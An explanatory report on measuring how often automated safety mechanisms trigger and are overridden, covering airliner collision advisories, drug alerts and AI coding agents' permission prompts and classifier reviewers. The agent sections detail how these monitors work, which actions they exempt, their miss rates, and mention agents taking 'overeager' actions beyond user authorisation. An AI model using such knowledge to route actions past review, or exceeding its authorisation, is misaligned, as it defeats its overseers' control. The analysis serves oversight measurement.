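# Reporting how often automated safety mechanisms trigger and how often people override them

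## Safety mechanisms that a person can overrule

Many automated systems contain a safety mechanism, which is a rule or model that monitors a process and warns, pauses, blocks or proposes a protective action when it detects a preset condition. Often a person can overrule it. Airliners carry equipment that signals pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. AI coding agents, which write and run code for a developer, wait for the developer's approval before running some commands. Regulators, hospitals, airlines and software companies count how often such mechanisms trigger and how often people override them, and use the counts to judge the mechanism, the people or both. These judgments are harder to make than they may seem, because how people treat a warning depends partly on which warnings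 they get.

### One event from start to finish

Every event of this kind has five stages. It starts with an activity, such as a flight or a programming session. The mechanism triggers when its trigger logic (the rules, thresholds, models and exemptions that determine when it acts) detects its condition. The mechanism then takes or proposes a protective action, and a person responds or fails to respond. The last stage is the outcome, which may be an accident, a short delay or nothing anyone notices. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a trigger could have occurred, such as flight hours or agent actions.

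In the air, the usual mechanism is TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report an aircraft's altitude. When it projects a conflict, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, which the pilots hear and see on their instruments. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, the advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the pilot should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) gives the example of an airliner on approach that is instructed to climb at once because a small aircraft is performing aerobatics beneath it.

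The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Pilots do not always comply. Eurocontrol's safety bulletin *Follow the RA!* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 pilot who received a "Climb" advisory but kept following a controller's instruction to descend. The 737 and an ATR 72 passed through the same height less than a nautical mile apart. If the 737 pilot had climbed, the two aircraft would have been 600 feet apart vertically.

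When a doctor enters a drug order, software compares it with the patient's record and alerts the doctor if it finds a problem, such as a second drug that interacts badly with the first. The doctor can then lower the dose, change the drug or cancel it, or can override the alert by leaving the order as it was. Doctors who override an alert often give a reason, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists the common ones. They include "will monitor", "patients tolerated before" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". Doctors who give the last reason are saying they will follow the alert's advice, even though they overrode it.

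The third example is a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The protective action is to hold the command back until the developer approves it. The developer may not be able to judge what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports about agents and file systems, points out that prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

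### Acceptance, veto and override

Saying yes to a safety mechanism can either keep its protection or remove it. In these examples, a pilot who says yes to the collision warning climbs and is protected, but a developer who says yes to the prompt removes the protection by letting the command run. A table that put "followed" and "approved" in the same column would therefore combine opposite outcomes.

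This report therefore defines people's responses by what they do with the protective action. *Acceptance* means letting the action stand or, where the mechanism only proposes it, carrying it out. A *veto* means stopping the action before it takes effect. An *override* is either a veto or a later reversal of the action. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of triggers on which a person decided.

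| Event | Protective action | Acceptance | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Climb | The pilot climbs | The pilot stays level or descends |
| Drug alert | Change or cancel the order | The doctor changes or cancels it | The doctor leaves it unchanged, or enters it again later |
| Agent's command | Hold the command back | The developer refuses the command | The developer approves the command |

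Override counts can miss people who first comply with a safety mechanism and later reverse that decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes how the same researchers changed their definition of an override between two studies. In the earlier study, they counted an override only when the doctor left the order unchanged. They then noticed that many doctors who had changed an order later prescribed the original again, so in the second study they also counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

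By this convention, a developer who approves a command at the prompt vetoes the mechanism's refusal. Many writers on AI agents instead use "veto" for a person blocking an AI's ordinary action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), for example, describes users who approve or reject individual operations and so retain "a veto over high-stakes actions". In this report's terms, a user who blocks such an action accepts the mechanism's refusal. The difference is only in terminology, but a reader who misses it will mistake a very high override rate for a very low one.

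### What silence means

People do not always answer. What follows from their silence depends on how the mechanism works, and four arrangements are common.

Some mechanisms wait for a person's approval. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 of them pause for the user to approve an action. Some pause before every action, some only when a command would reach outside a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer), and some when the command matches a list of dangerous patterns. In all of them, the action stays blocked until the user approves it. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, there may be nobody to ask. The program then denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged in advance for a rule or another program to approve it. In the log, such a denial looks as if a person accepted the block, but it should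 be excluded from an override rate because no person made the decision.

Other mechanisms act unless someone stops them. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the resolution advisory itself while the pilots monitor it. The scale of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, includes a level at which the person has a limited time to veto what the computer is about to do. Doing nothing then formally counts as acceptance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, discusses a person who monitors such a system and deliberately does not intervene. Readers of a log that records only interventions could not tell this person from one who had fallen asleep.

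A mechanism that only advises leaves the protective action entirely to the person. Without the Airbus function, a "Climb" advisory has no effect until the pilot disconnects the autopilot and climbs. Doing nothing therefore has the same effect as an override, even if the pilot did not choose to override the advisory. The exception is an advisory to keep the present vertical speed, which a pilot can follow by doing nothing. Eurocontrol reports that about a third of Airbus A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family flew with the automatic function enabled in September 2021. On those aircraft, a pilot counted as "did not respond" would have let the autopilot follow the advisory, while on the rest the advisory would usually have gone unfollowed.

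Finally, some mechanisms block an action until someone overrides them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can send a risky request to a second AI agent for review instead of stopping for a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with a denial can open a list of recent denials and approve one of them for a single retry. The reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it. If the user does nothing, the request stays blocked, as it does with a mechanism that waits for approval. But finding and reversing a denial takes more effort than answering a question on the screen, which is reason enough to expect fewer overrides.

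Hospital software has its own terms for these mechanisms, but their meanings vary. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as an alert that the prescriber must respond to before going on, so ticking a box might be enough. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines it as one that either prevents the order altogether or allows it only after a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist. Two hospitals could therefore both report overrides of "hard stops" when one hospital's stops are much harder to override than the other's.

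The automated reviewer can also fail to return a verdict. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Claude Code, in the mode where a model reviews commands in the user's place, denies an action when the server returns no verdict on it. Such a denial is not evidence that the action was dangerous, so a careful count would separate these denials from those based on a verdict.

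### When a trigger is right

Judging people who override a mechanism requires knowing whether it was right to trigger. A *warranted trigger* is one that an independent judge, using stated criteria, finds justified. Aviation has unusually definite criteria. According to Eurocontrol's guide, a collision-avoidance advisory below about 10,000 feet counts as a nuisance unless, without the system, the aircraft would have come within 1.2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Analysts work this out afterwards from recorded data. Pilots cannot establish it in the cockpit, and the guide tells them not to try.

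Suppose a judge has examined every action an agent proposed in some period, including those that did not trigger the mechanism, and that "warranted" means the action was dangerous. The counts below are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mechanism triggered | 88 | 792 | 880 |
| Mechanism did not trigger | 12 | 9,108 | 9,120 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous, 100 of 10,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases in which the mechanism triggers, 88 of 100, or 88%. The other 12 are misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it triggers, 792 of 9,900, or 8%. *Precision* is the share of triggers that occur in dangerous cases, 88 of 880, or 10%.

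People regularly confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 8% means that 8% of the harmless cases trigger an alarm, not that 8% of the alarms are false. In this table, 90% of the alarms are false, because the harmless cases outnumber the dangerous ones by 99 to 1, and even 8% of them is far more than all the dangerous cases.

A classifier's precision, the share of its blocks that are warranted, depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate of 0.4% for the classifier that reviews commands in the user's place, and a miss rate of 17%, the latter measured on only 52 real dangerous actions. At these error rates, about two thirds of the classifier's blocks would be warranted if 1 action in 100 were dangerous, but only about one in six if 1 in 1,000 were. Anthropic measured the two rates on separate collections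 of cases, so they do not give the base rate in ordinary use, which is needed to calculate the precision.

### What a 90% override rate can mean

Alert fatigue and automation bias can both affect how people respond to a safety mechanism. *Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many alerts, most of which need no action. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output mainly because it is automated.

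Alert fatigue usually raises the override rate, because dismissing a drug alert or approving a command is the quickest way back to work. Automation bias should lower the rate when people defer to the safety mechanism. With a coding agent, automation bias could just as well raise the rate, because the developer faces two automated systems and may defer to the agent that proposed the command.

Pressure from managers can also distort the override rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish employment advisers who had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A low override rate in such an office would be poor evidence that the algorithm was right. The algorithm was not a safety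 mechanism, but people who supervise one can face the same pressures.

Now suppose that people override 792 of 880 triggers, or 90%. If the triggers are those in the table, the people may have made no mistakes, letting all 792 harmless commands run and refusing the 88 dangerous ones. The problem is then the trigger. If instead half of the 880 triggers were warranted, people overrode at least 352 warranted triggers, and the problem is mostly the people or what the prompt let them see. Both problems can also occur together. If reviewers override nine in ten of the triggers in the table without reading them, about 79 of the 88 dangerous commands will run, and the reviewers may have picked up the habit from the 792 false alarms.

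Real figures are open to the same doubt. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* studied a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of very severe interaction alerts. It found faults in the trigger, which searched for interacting drugs over too long an interval and left out patient measurements relevant to the risk. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this more to the users, many of whom it suspects of clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe and routine commands. A reader could not tell from the two percentages alone which system had the worse trigger or which had the less careful users.

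## Deciding what counts as a trigger, an acceptance and an override

An override rate depends on the rules for sorting raw events into triggers, acceptances and overrides. In one set of European collision-avoidance data, the override rate is 10% or 62%, depending on how the analyst classifies pilots who responded late, weakly or too strongly. An analyst who has already seen the results can pick rules that produce a preferred rate, so it is best to write down and date the rules before anyone opens the data.

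Those figures come from a Eurocontrol study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). It analysed twelve months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering over nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), the aircraft's transponder also reports it to radar stations on the ground. The analysts could therefore compare what each advisory required with the aircraft's vertical speed a few seconds later, without relying on pilots' own reports.

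### One event or several

The recordings contain 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory. Both aircraft received one in 172 of these encounters, so there were 1,256 first advisories. TCAS can also change an advisory during a conflict, and counting every change brings the total to 1,503. All three are defensible counts of triggers, and the largest is 39% higher than the smallest.

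Analysts who want to know how often conflicts arise should count encounters, while those judging pilots should count first advisories, because each one required a decision from a separate crew. Of the 169 second advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski assessed, more than 81% were weaker than the one before. TCAS issues a weaker advisory when the aircraft already have enough vertical distance between them, so that the pilot does not stray further than necessary from the assigned altitude. If these later advisories are counted as new triggers, pilots who respond well add to the count, and an airline's total could rise because its pilots improved, even with no change in traffic.

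Pilots also have less time to begin responding to later advisories. Eurocontrol and IATA, the airlines' trade association, published *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) as guidance for airlines that grade their pilots' responses. It allows 5 seconds to begin responding to a first advisory but only 2.5 seconds for a later one. A table that includes both first and later advisories should put them in separate rows.

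Coding agents also raise the problem of how to count repeated triggers. Suppose a developer refuses a command four times, the agent keeps proposing it with trivial changes, and the developer approves it the fifth time. The override rate is 20% if each prompt counts separately, but 100% if all five count as one event decided by the last answer. The second rate is the better description because the command ran. A grouping rule has to state what makes two triggers the same (the same command, say, or the same drug for the same patient) and how much time may pass between them.

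A published count needs an edition number as well as a counting rule, because totals can change as analysts clean their data even when the rule is fixed. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) reported 1,373 advisories in 1,022 encounters in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first edition of their study. The 2022 edition has more of both, although the analysts had removed duplicates in the meantime.

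### Triggers too short to answer

TCAS can end an advisory after only 5 seconds, the same time the pilot has to begin the manoeuvre. Following the guidance, Michalski and Drozdowski excluded advisories shorter than 8 seconds, which left 1,176 first advisories.

Other counts include short advisories. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a 2017 Eurocontrol pilot survey, lists the reasons pilots gave for not following an advisory. In 15% of cases, the advisory had ended before the pilot could respond. The survey counted these cases as "not followed", while the radar study would have excluded many of them. The excluded advisories should count as triggers because they still happened, but they should be left out of the override rate.

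A minimum duration is reasonable for TCAS because pilots cannot end an advisory just by climbing quickly. According to IATA and Eurocontrol, TCAS withdraws an advisory when the aircraft start moving apart or will pass far enough apart horizontally. But a permission prompt lasts until the developer answers it, so dropping every prompt that lasted under 8 seconds would remove the hurried approvals, which a reader most wants to know about. An analyst should not use a minimum duration when the person's response ends the trigger.

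### How quickly a pilot can comply

International standards allow a pilot 5 seconds to react to an advisory and then call for a vertical acceleration of 0.25g, which changes the aircraft's vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A "Climb" advisory normally requires 1,500 feet per minute. Reaching that rate from level flight takes 3.1 seconds, so a pilot who uses the whole reaction time reaches it 8.1 seconds after the advisory. At 8 seconds the aircraft is still slightly too slow, climbing at 1,448 feet per minute.

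The guidance offers two ways to grade the response. Method A compares the vertical speed at a chosen moment with fixed bands. For a "Climb" advisory, a climb of 1,201 to 2,200 feet per minute counts as followed, a slower climb as not followed, a faster climb as excessive, and any descent as opposite. When a climbing aircraft receives a "Level off" advisory, a climb of more than 500 feet per minute counts as opposite.

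Method B takes account of what the aircraft was doing when the advisory arrived. For a "Climb" advisory, the pilot is following if the vertical speed *t* seconds later is above this target, in feet per minute:

target = min(*V* + 483 × (*t* − 5), 1,500) − 300

Here *V* is the vertical speed when the advisory arrived, negative in a descent, and the 300 is a tolerance for imprecise data. Method B classes a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed by more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction. It also has a category for weak responses, in which the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the right direction but not by enough.

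The table applies both methods at second 8 to an imaginary pilot who waits 5 seconds and then accelerates at exactly 0.25g.

| Advisory | Vertical speed at the advisory (ft/min) | Vertical speed at second 8 (ft/min) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | +1,448 | Followed | Followed |
| Climb | −1,000 | +448 | Not followed | Followed |
| Climb | −2,000 | −552 | Opposite | Followed |
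| Level off | +2,100 | +652 | Opposite | Followed |

The last row is close to an ordinary case. Michalski and Drozdowski found that climbing aircraft had an average vertical speed of more than 2,100 feet per minute when they received a level-off advisory. Under Method A, any pilot who was climbing faster than about 1,950 feet per minute counts as flying the wrong way at second 8, even if they respond exactly as the standard expects.

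Real radar data are messier than the table suggests. The messages carry no time stamp, and Drozdowski and Michalski estimate that their "second 8" could be as late as second 11, which gives pilots extra time to respond. But the software that tracks the aircraft lags behind changes in vertical speed, which makes pilots' responses appear later than they were. The table therefore shows how Method A can go wrong but not how often it did.

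### The same advisories under two methods

The study's main results are that 38% of advisories counted as followed under Method A and 55% under Method B, both at second 8. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of advisories. Method B's total is only 894 because it includes just 624 of the 759 level-off advisories. Exactly 624 level-off advisories lasted 16 seconds or longer, so the shorter ones are probably missing from the total.

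The study's tables by country of registration allow a fairer comparison, since they cover all 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories under both methods. The table below adds up their counts and corrects one misprint, a total of 26 opposite responses where the entries above it add up to 265.

| Response at second 8 | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
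| Weak | (within "not followed") | 318 (31%) |
| Not followed | 247 (24%) | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |
| Total | 1,029 | 1,029 |

Method B removes nearly all the responses that Method A classifies as opposite. Most of these were responses to level-off advisories, where Method A classifies 315 of 759 as opposite and Method B classifies one. In their 2020 article, Drozdowski and Michalski had explained that in these cases pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. Method A does not establish that, because it gives the same grade to a pilot who increases vertical speed and to one who has already cut a climb from 2,100 feet per minute to 652.

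Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds* made the result sound even starker, reporting that almost two-thirds of pilots had responded incorrectly. That figure is roughly 100% minus the 38%, and it includes pilots who were on their way to the required rate.

The choice of method explains only part of the low compliance. Pilots followed 24% of climb and descend advisories by Method A and only 31% by Method B. Of the 22 aircraft flying level when a "Climb" advisory arrived, 15 showed no response at second 8 even by Method B. Limits on acceleration cannot explain this, because an aircraft in level flight has time to reach most of the required rate.

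Michalski and Drozdowski leave open which method is better and say that data recorded on board may be needed to decide. Method B seems better for judging pilots at second 8, because Method A can grade a textbook response as opposite. But they devised Method B after experts had objected to the first results, and fixing the rules in advance is supposed to prevent that. They dealt with this properly by keeping Method A and publishing both sets of results. IATA and Eurocontrol also offer a spreadsheet that grades a response by both methods, so an airline can do the same.

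### Partial, late, excessive, opposite and missing responses

The override rate depends on which pilot responses count as acceptances and which as overrides, and the largest disputed group is the 318 weak responses. Counting only "followed" as acceptance gives an override rate of 62% by Method A and 45% by Method B. The Method B rate falls to 10% if every pilot who moved in the required direction counts as accepting, including those who responded too strongly.

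The choice of which responses count as following an advisory can reverse a comparison. Under Method B, pilots of aircraft registered in the member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed 55.0% of advisories and other pilots followed 52.2%. If weak responses also count, the figures are 84.8% and 88.2%. Michalski and Drozdowski rightly concluded that the groups did not clearly differ.

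A weak climb is better classed as a *partial acceptance* than as an override, because an override means setting the protective action aside. A case where a developer deletes the most dangerous line of a script and runs the rest is better classed the same way. Partial acceptances need their own row in the table, though, because a weak climb may not be enough and the rest of the script may still do damage.

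An *excessive response* is also an acceptance, but it can carry the aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. A *late response* is an acceptance after the deadline. In one encounter in the study, the pilot complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory, when Method A had already recorded an opposite response.

*Opposite responses* are overrides, and a single measurement can miss them. IATA and Eurocontrol describe pilots who began to climb when they should have descended, but corrected themselves within seconds. By second 8, such a pilot may look fully compliant, so IATA and Eurocontrol ask airlines to search their flight data separately for these initial errors.

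A pilot who does nothing when an advisory requires a change also fails to take the protective action. Radar cannot show whether the pilot chose to ignore the advisory or did not register it, or whether an autopilot flew the response. IATA and Eurocontrol ask airlines to check whether the automatic function was engaged. Pilots may also have a good reason not to follow an advisory, since stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. Not following it is still an override, and the reason belongs in a separate column. If analysts removed overrides they considered justified, the override rate would depend on their opinion of each case.

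Finally, some responses are *missing*. Of the 1,176 advisories, 144 told pilots only to avoid certain vertical speeds. The radar messages did not include these limits, so nobody could grade the responses. If pilots followed all 144, Method A's 38% would rise to 45%, and if they followed none, it would fall to 33%. Readers can calculate such bounds themselves if the publisher gives the number of ungraded triggers.

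### Moving the deadline

Michalski and Drozdowski also graded responses at seconds 12 and 16. Under Method A, the share of advisories followed rose from 38% at second 8 to 55% at second 12 and 58% at second 16, while excessive responses rose from 4% to 11% and then 20%. Opposite responses became rarer at each step, as the table shows for level-off advisories that told climbing aircraft to stop climbing.

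| Moment of grading | Advisories lasting that long | Opposite by Method A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second 8 | 406 | 42.3% |
| Second 12 | 375 | 22.3% |
| Second 16 | 342 | 13.7% |

These percentages describe different samples, because advisories that had ended by second 12 or 16 drop out. Losing the worst responses could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. At second 8 there were 172 opposite responses, and 64 advisories dropped out by second 16. Even if all 64 had been opposite, 108 of the remaining 342 would have been opposite at second 8. Only 47 were opposite at second 16, so at least 61 pilots had left the opposite category, and many of them had probably just needed more time.

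Under Method B, the overall share of advisories followed fell only slightly, from 55.0% at second 8 to 53.7% at second 12. Many individual responses can change even when the total barely does. Among 282 level-off advisories to descending aircraft, pilots were following 194 at second 8 and 191 at second 12, but 82 of the 282 responses changed category in those four seconds. These included 35 that went from weak to following and 24 that went from following to weak.

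To compare deadlines, an analyst should grade the same triggers at each one. For TCAS, that means using only the advisories that lasted until the latest deadline and reporting how many ended sooner.

### Checking the categories against separation

One way to test response categories is to check whether they correspond to what happened to the aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski measured the vertical distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. They excluded excessive responses and kept only encounters with a single advisory in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, which reduced the sample to 87. The table gives the average distance by Method A, with the number of cases in brackets.

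| Advisory | Followed | Not followed | Opposite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Climb | 643 ft (1) | 331 ft (11) | 268 ft (8) |
| Descend | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12) | 60 ft (2) |
| Level off, from a descent | 688 ft (17) | 565 ft (3) | 637 ft (13) |
| Level off, from a climb | 615 ft (6) | 836 ft (3) | 872 ft (7) |

For climb and descend advisories, the distances fall in the expected order, but the 643-foot figure comes from a single encounter. Method B shows a similar pattern, also in small groups. The distance averaged 625 feet in two encounters where pilots followed a "Climb" advisory and 297 feet in 17 where they did not respond.

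In the last row, pilots who did the opposite of what TCAS advised seem to have been the safest. This is probably because controllers had already assigned these aircraft altitudes 1,000 feet apart. TCAS does not receive controllers' instructions, so it issued an advisory when it detected the aircraft closing fast. A pilot who levelled off late, at the assigned altitude, then passed the other aircraft at a comfortable distance, which was 952 feet in the encounter where the pilot took over 20 seconds.

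Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that these distances confirm the benefit of following advisories, but they also say there were too few such cases for statistically significant conclusions. The second statement is better supported. Showing that an override did harm also requires estimating what would have happened without it.

### Earlier estimates and newer figures

*TCAS RA Survey* reports that, before the 2017 survey, estimates of how often pilots failed to follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. This is unsurprising, given that one set of radar data yielded anything from 10% to 62%. Some of the 1% to 35% range may reflect real differences between airlines or regions, but we can't tell how much without the definitions behind each estimate.

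The survey drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries and led to an estimate of about 11%. This is close to the 10% that Method B gives when weak and excessive responses count as acceptances. The agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because the pilots chose whether to take part, were recalling up to five years of flying, and included advisories too short to respond to. About 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory had been involved in at least one that was not followed, but this is a share of pilots, not of advisories, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

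IATA now recommends that airlines adopt Method B, and announced that it would add Method B indicators in 2025 to the dashboard it runs for airlines that share flight data. It is unconfirmed whether it did so. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the radar study last updated in March 2025, still gives the results described here. CANSO (2025), the association of air traffic service providers, has more recent figures, which show a worldwide decline in the number of advisories for December 2025. These figures count triggers and don't cover how pilots responded. Airlines hold the onboard recordings that could settle the choice between the methods, but Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines typically do not share the results.

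### Definitions to publish

Anyone who publishes an override rate should state the following alongside it:

- **Unit:** whether one trigger is an encounter, a decision by one person or a single alert.
- **Grouping:** what makes repeated alerts the same event, the longest gap allowed between them, and which response decides the outcome.
- **Minimum duration:** the cut-off, the reason for it and the number of triggers it excludes.
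- **Deadline:** when the clock starts, when the analyst grades the response, and why a competent person could have complied by then.
- **Response categories:** the exact boundaries of full, partial, late, excessive, opposite and absent responses, and which of them count as overrides.
- **Ungraded triggers:** how many there were and why nobody could grade them.
- **Changes:** the date on which the analysts fixed the rules and, if they changed them later, the results under both the old rules and the new.

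## Measuring how often the mechanism triggers

A count of triggers is hard to interpret until the analyst divides it by exposure, such as flight hours. The 1,084 encounters in the European radar study, for example, come to about 1.2 per 10,000 flight hours. An airline that doubles its flying should expect roughly twice as many advisories, but the rate should stay about the same unless something else has changed. Flight hours suit TCAS because it works for nearly the whole flight. AI agents have no equally obvious unit because most of their actions never reach the safety mechanism.

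### Seven denials among 10,000 actions

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, a second AI agent that reviews Codex's risky requests, show how much the choice of exposure matters. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

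| Event | Number | Share of reviewed actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request to leave the sandbox | 720 | 100% | 7.2% |
| Denial | 7 | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Stop for the user | 3 | 0.42% | 0.03% |

Both denial rates are correct. The 0.97% rate measures how strict the reviewer is with the requests it receives, and the 0.07% rate measures how often an agent is denied as it works. OpenAI publishes both as approval rates, 99.1% and 99.93%.

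One rate can also change while the other stays the same. OpenAI advises developers to give their agents access to folders they use routinely, so that harmless requests no longer need review. If a developer does this and 360 of the 720 requests disappear, the same 7 denials become 1.94% of reviewed actions but remain 0.07% of all actions. Someone who saw only the first rate might conclude that the agent had become more dangerous or the reviewer stricter, when neither had changed.

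The share of all actions that are denied can also mislead. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. Those commands skip auto-review, so a rule like this can reduce the number of denials without making anything safer. Publishers should report how many actions were taken, reviewed and denied, and say which actions are exempt from review.

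The snapshot also contains two different triggers, approval prompts and denials. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person, but only three did, which is 240 times fewer (OpenAI says roughly 200). A chart that counted approval prompts before Auto-review was introduced and denials afterward would show a drop from 720 to 7, even though the agents were doing the same work.

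### Exemptions and stages in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's commands in the user's place, exempts most actions from review. In March 2026, Anthropic described three tiers of actions. The first consists of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and whatever the user's settings allow. The second consists of edits to files inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and undo later. The classifier reviews only the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

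User settings also change how many actions the mechanism checks. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. As these rules spread, prompts per session in Manual mode would fall even if Anthropic changed nothing. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so a developer who switches to it may have more actions reviewed than before.

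The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reconsiders the action, reasoning about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and the miss rate on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

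| | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it cannot block one that the first stage let through. It can therefore reduce false positives but can only add to the misses, so it is worth using only if the reduction justifies the added misses. Here it removes about 95% of the false positives and more than doubles the misses.

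The false positive column is more reliable than the column of misses because it is based on 10,000 actions rather than 52. The 95% interval for the false positive rate (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and its interval is about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% comes to 3.4 actions out of 52. Anthropic does not explain the fraction, but it may have averaged several runs.

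Anthropic collected the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier could well do worse on those.

### From actions to sessions

A false positive rate of 0.4% per action sounds negligible, but developers experience sessions, not single actions. If *p* is the chance that the classifier blocks a harmless action and a session contains *n* of them, the chance of at least one denial is

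1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.004, a session of 26 reviewed harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial, and a session of 100 has a 33% chance. The formula assumes denials are independent, but an agent may retry a blocked command and be denied again, so the same number of denials would fall in fewer sessions.

Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But by the same calculation, false alarms alone would produce that 10% if a typical session had 26 harmless reviewed actions and no dangerous ones. Interpreting the figure requires the number of reviewed actions per session and someone's judgement of whether the denials were warranted.

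The denominator of the 0.4% rate is uncertain because Anthropic describes the 10,000 actions only as real tool calls. If half of them belonged to exempt tiers, the rate among reviewed actions would be 0.8%, and 26 reviewed actions would have a 19% chance of including at least one denial. Denials per session are also capped, because auto mode returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews, so the two products' denial counts per session are not directly comparable.

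### How many denials are warranted

The classifier's precision falls as dangerous actions become rarer. The table applies Anthropic's final error rates to 10,000 reviewed actions, first with 10 dangerous actions among them and then with one. The fractions are long-run averages.

| | 10 dangerous | 1 dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 40.0 | 40.0 |
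| All denials | 48.3 | 40.8 |
| Precision | 17% | 2% |

When dangerous actions are ten times rarer, precision falls from 17% to 2%, but the total number of denials falls only from 48 to 41. Most denials are of harmless actions, so the trigger count is a poor measure of how common dangerous actions are. The wide interval around the miss rate has little effect on precision. If the mechanism missed 9% of dangerous actions instead of 17%, precision in the first column would be 19%, and if it missed 30%, precision would be 15%.

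An independent judge can measure precision without guessing the base rate, by examining a random sample of denials and counting the warranted ones. A few hundred denials are enough for a useful estimate. OpenAI has not published such a judgement for its 7 denials. Its 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved, so the remaining 0.9% could be false alarms or requests that users had approved carelessly and Auto-review correctly denied.

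### Finding the misses

Misses are harder to count because they don't trigger the mechanism. The basic method is to have a judge look for dangerous actions in a random sample of those that did not trigger it. If 50,000 actions did not trigger the mechanism and the judge finds 2 dangerous ones in a sample of 1,000, the estimate is 100 misses.

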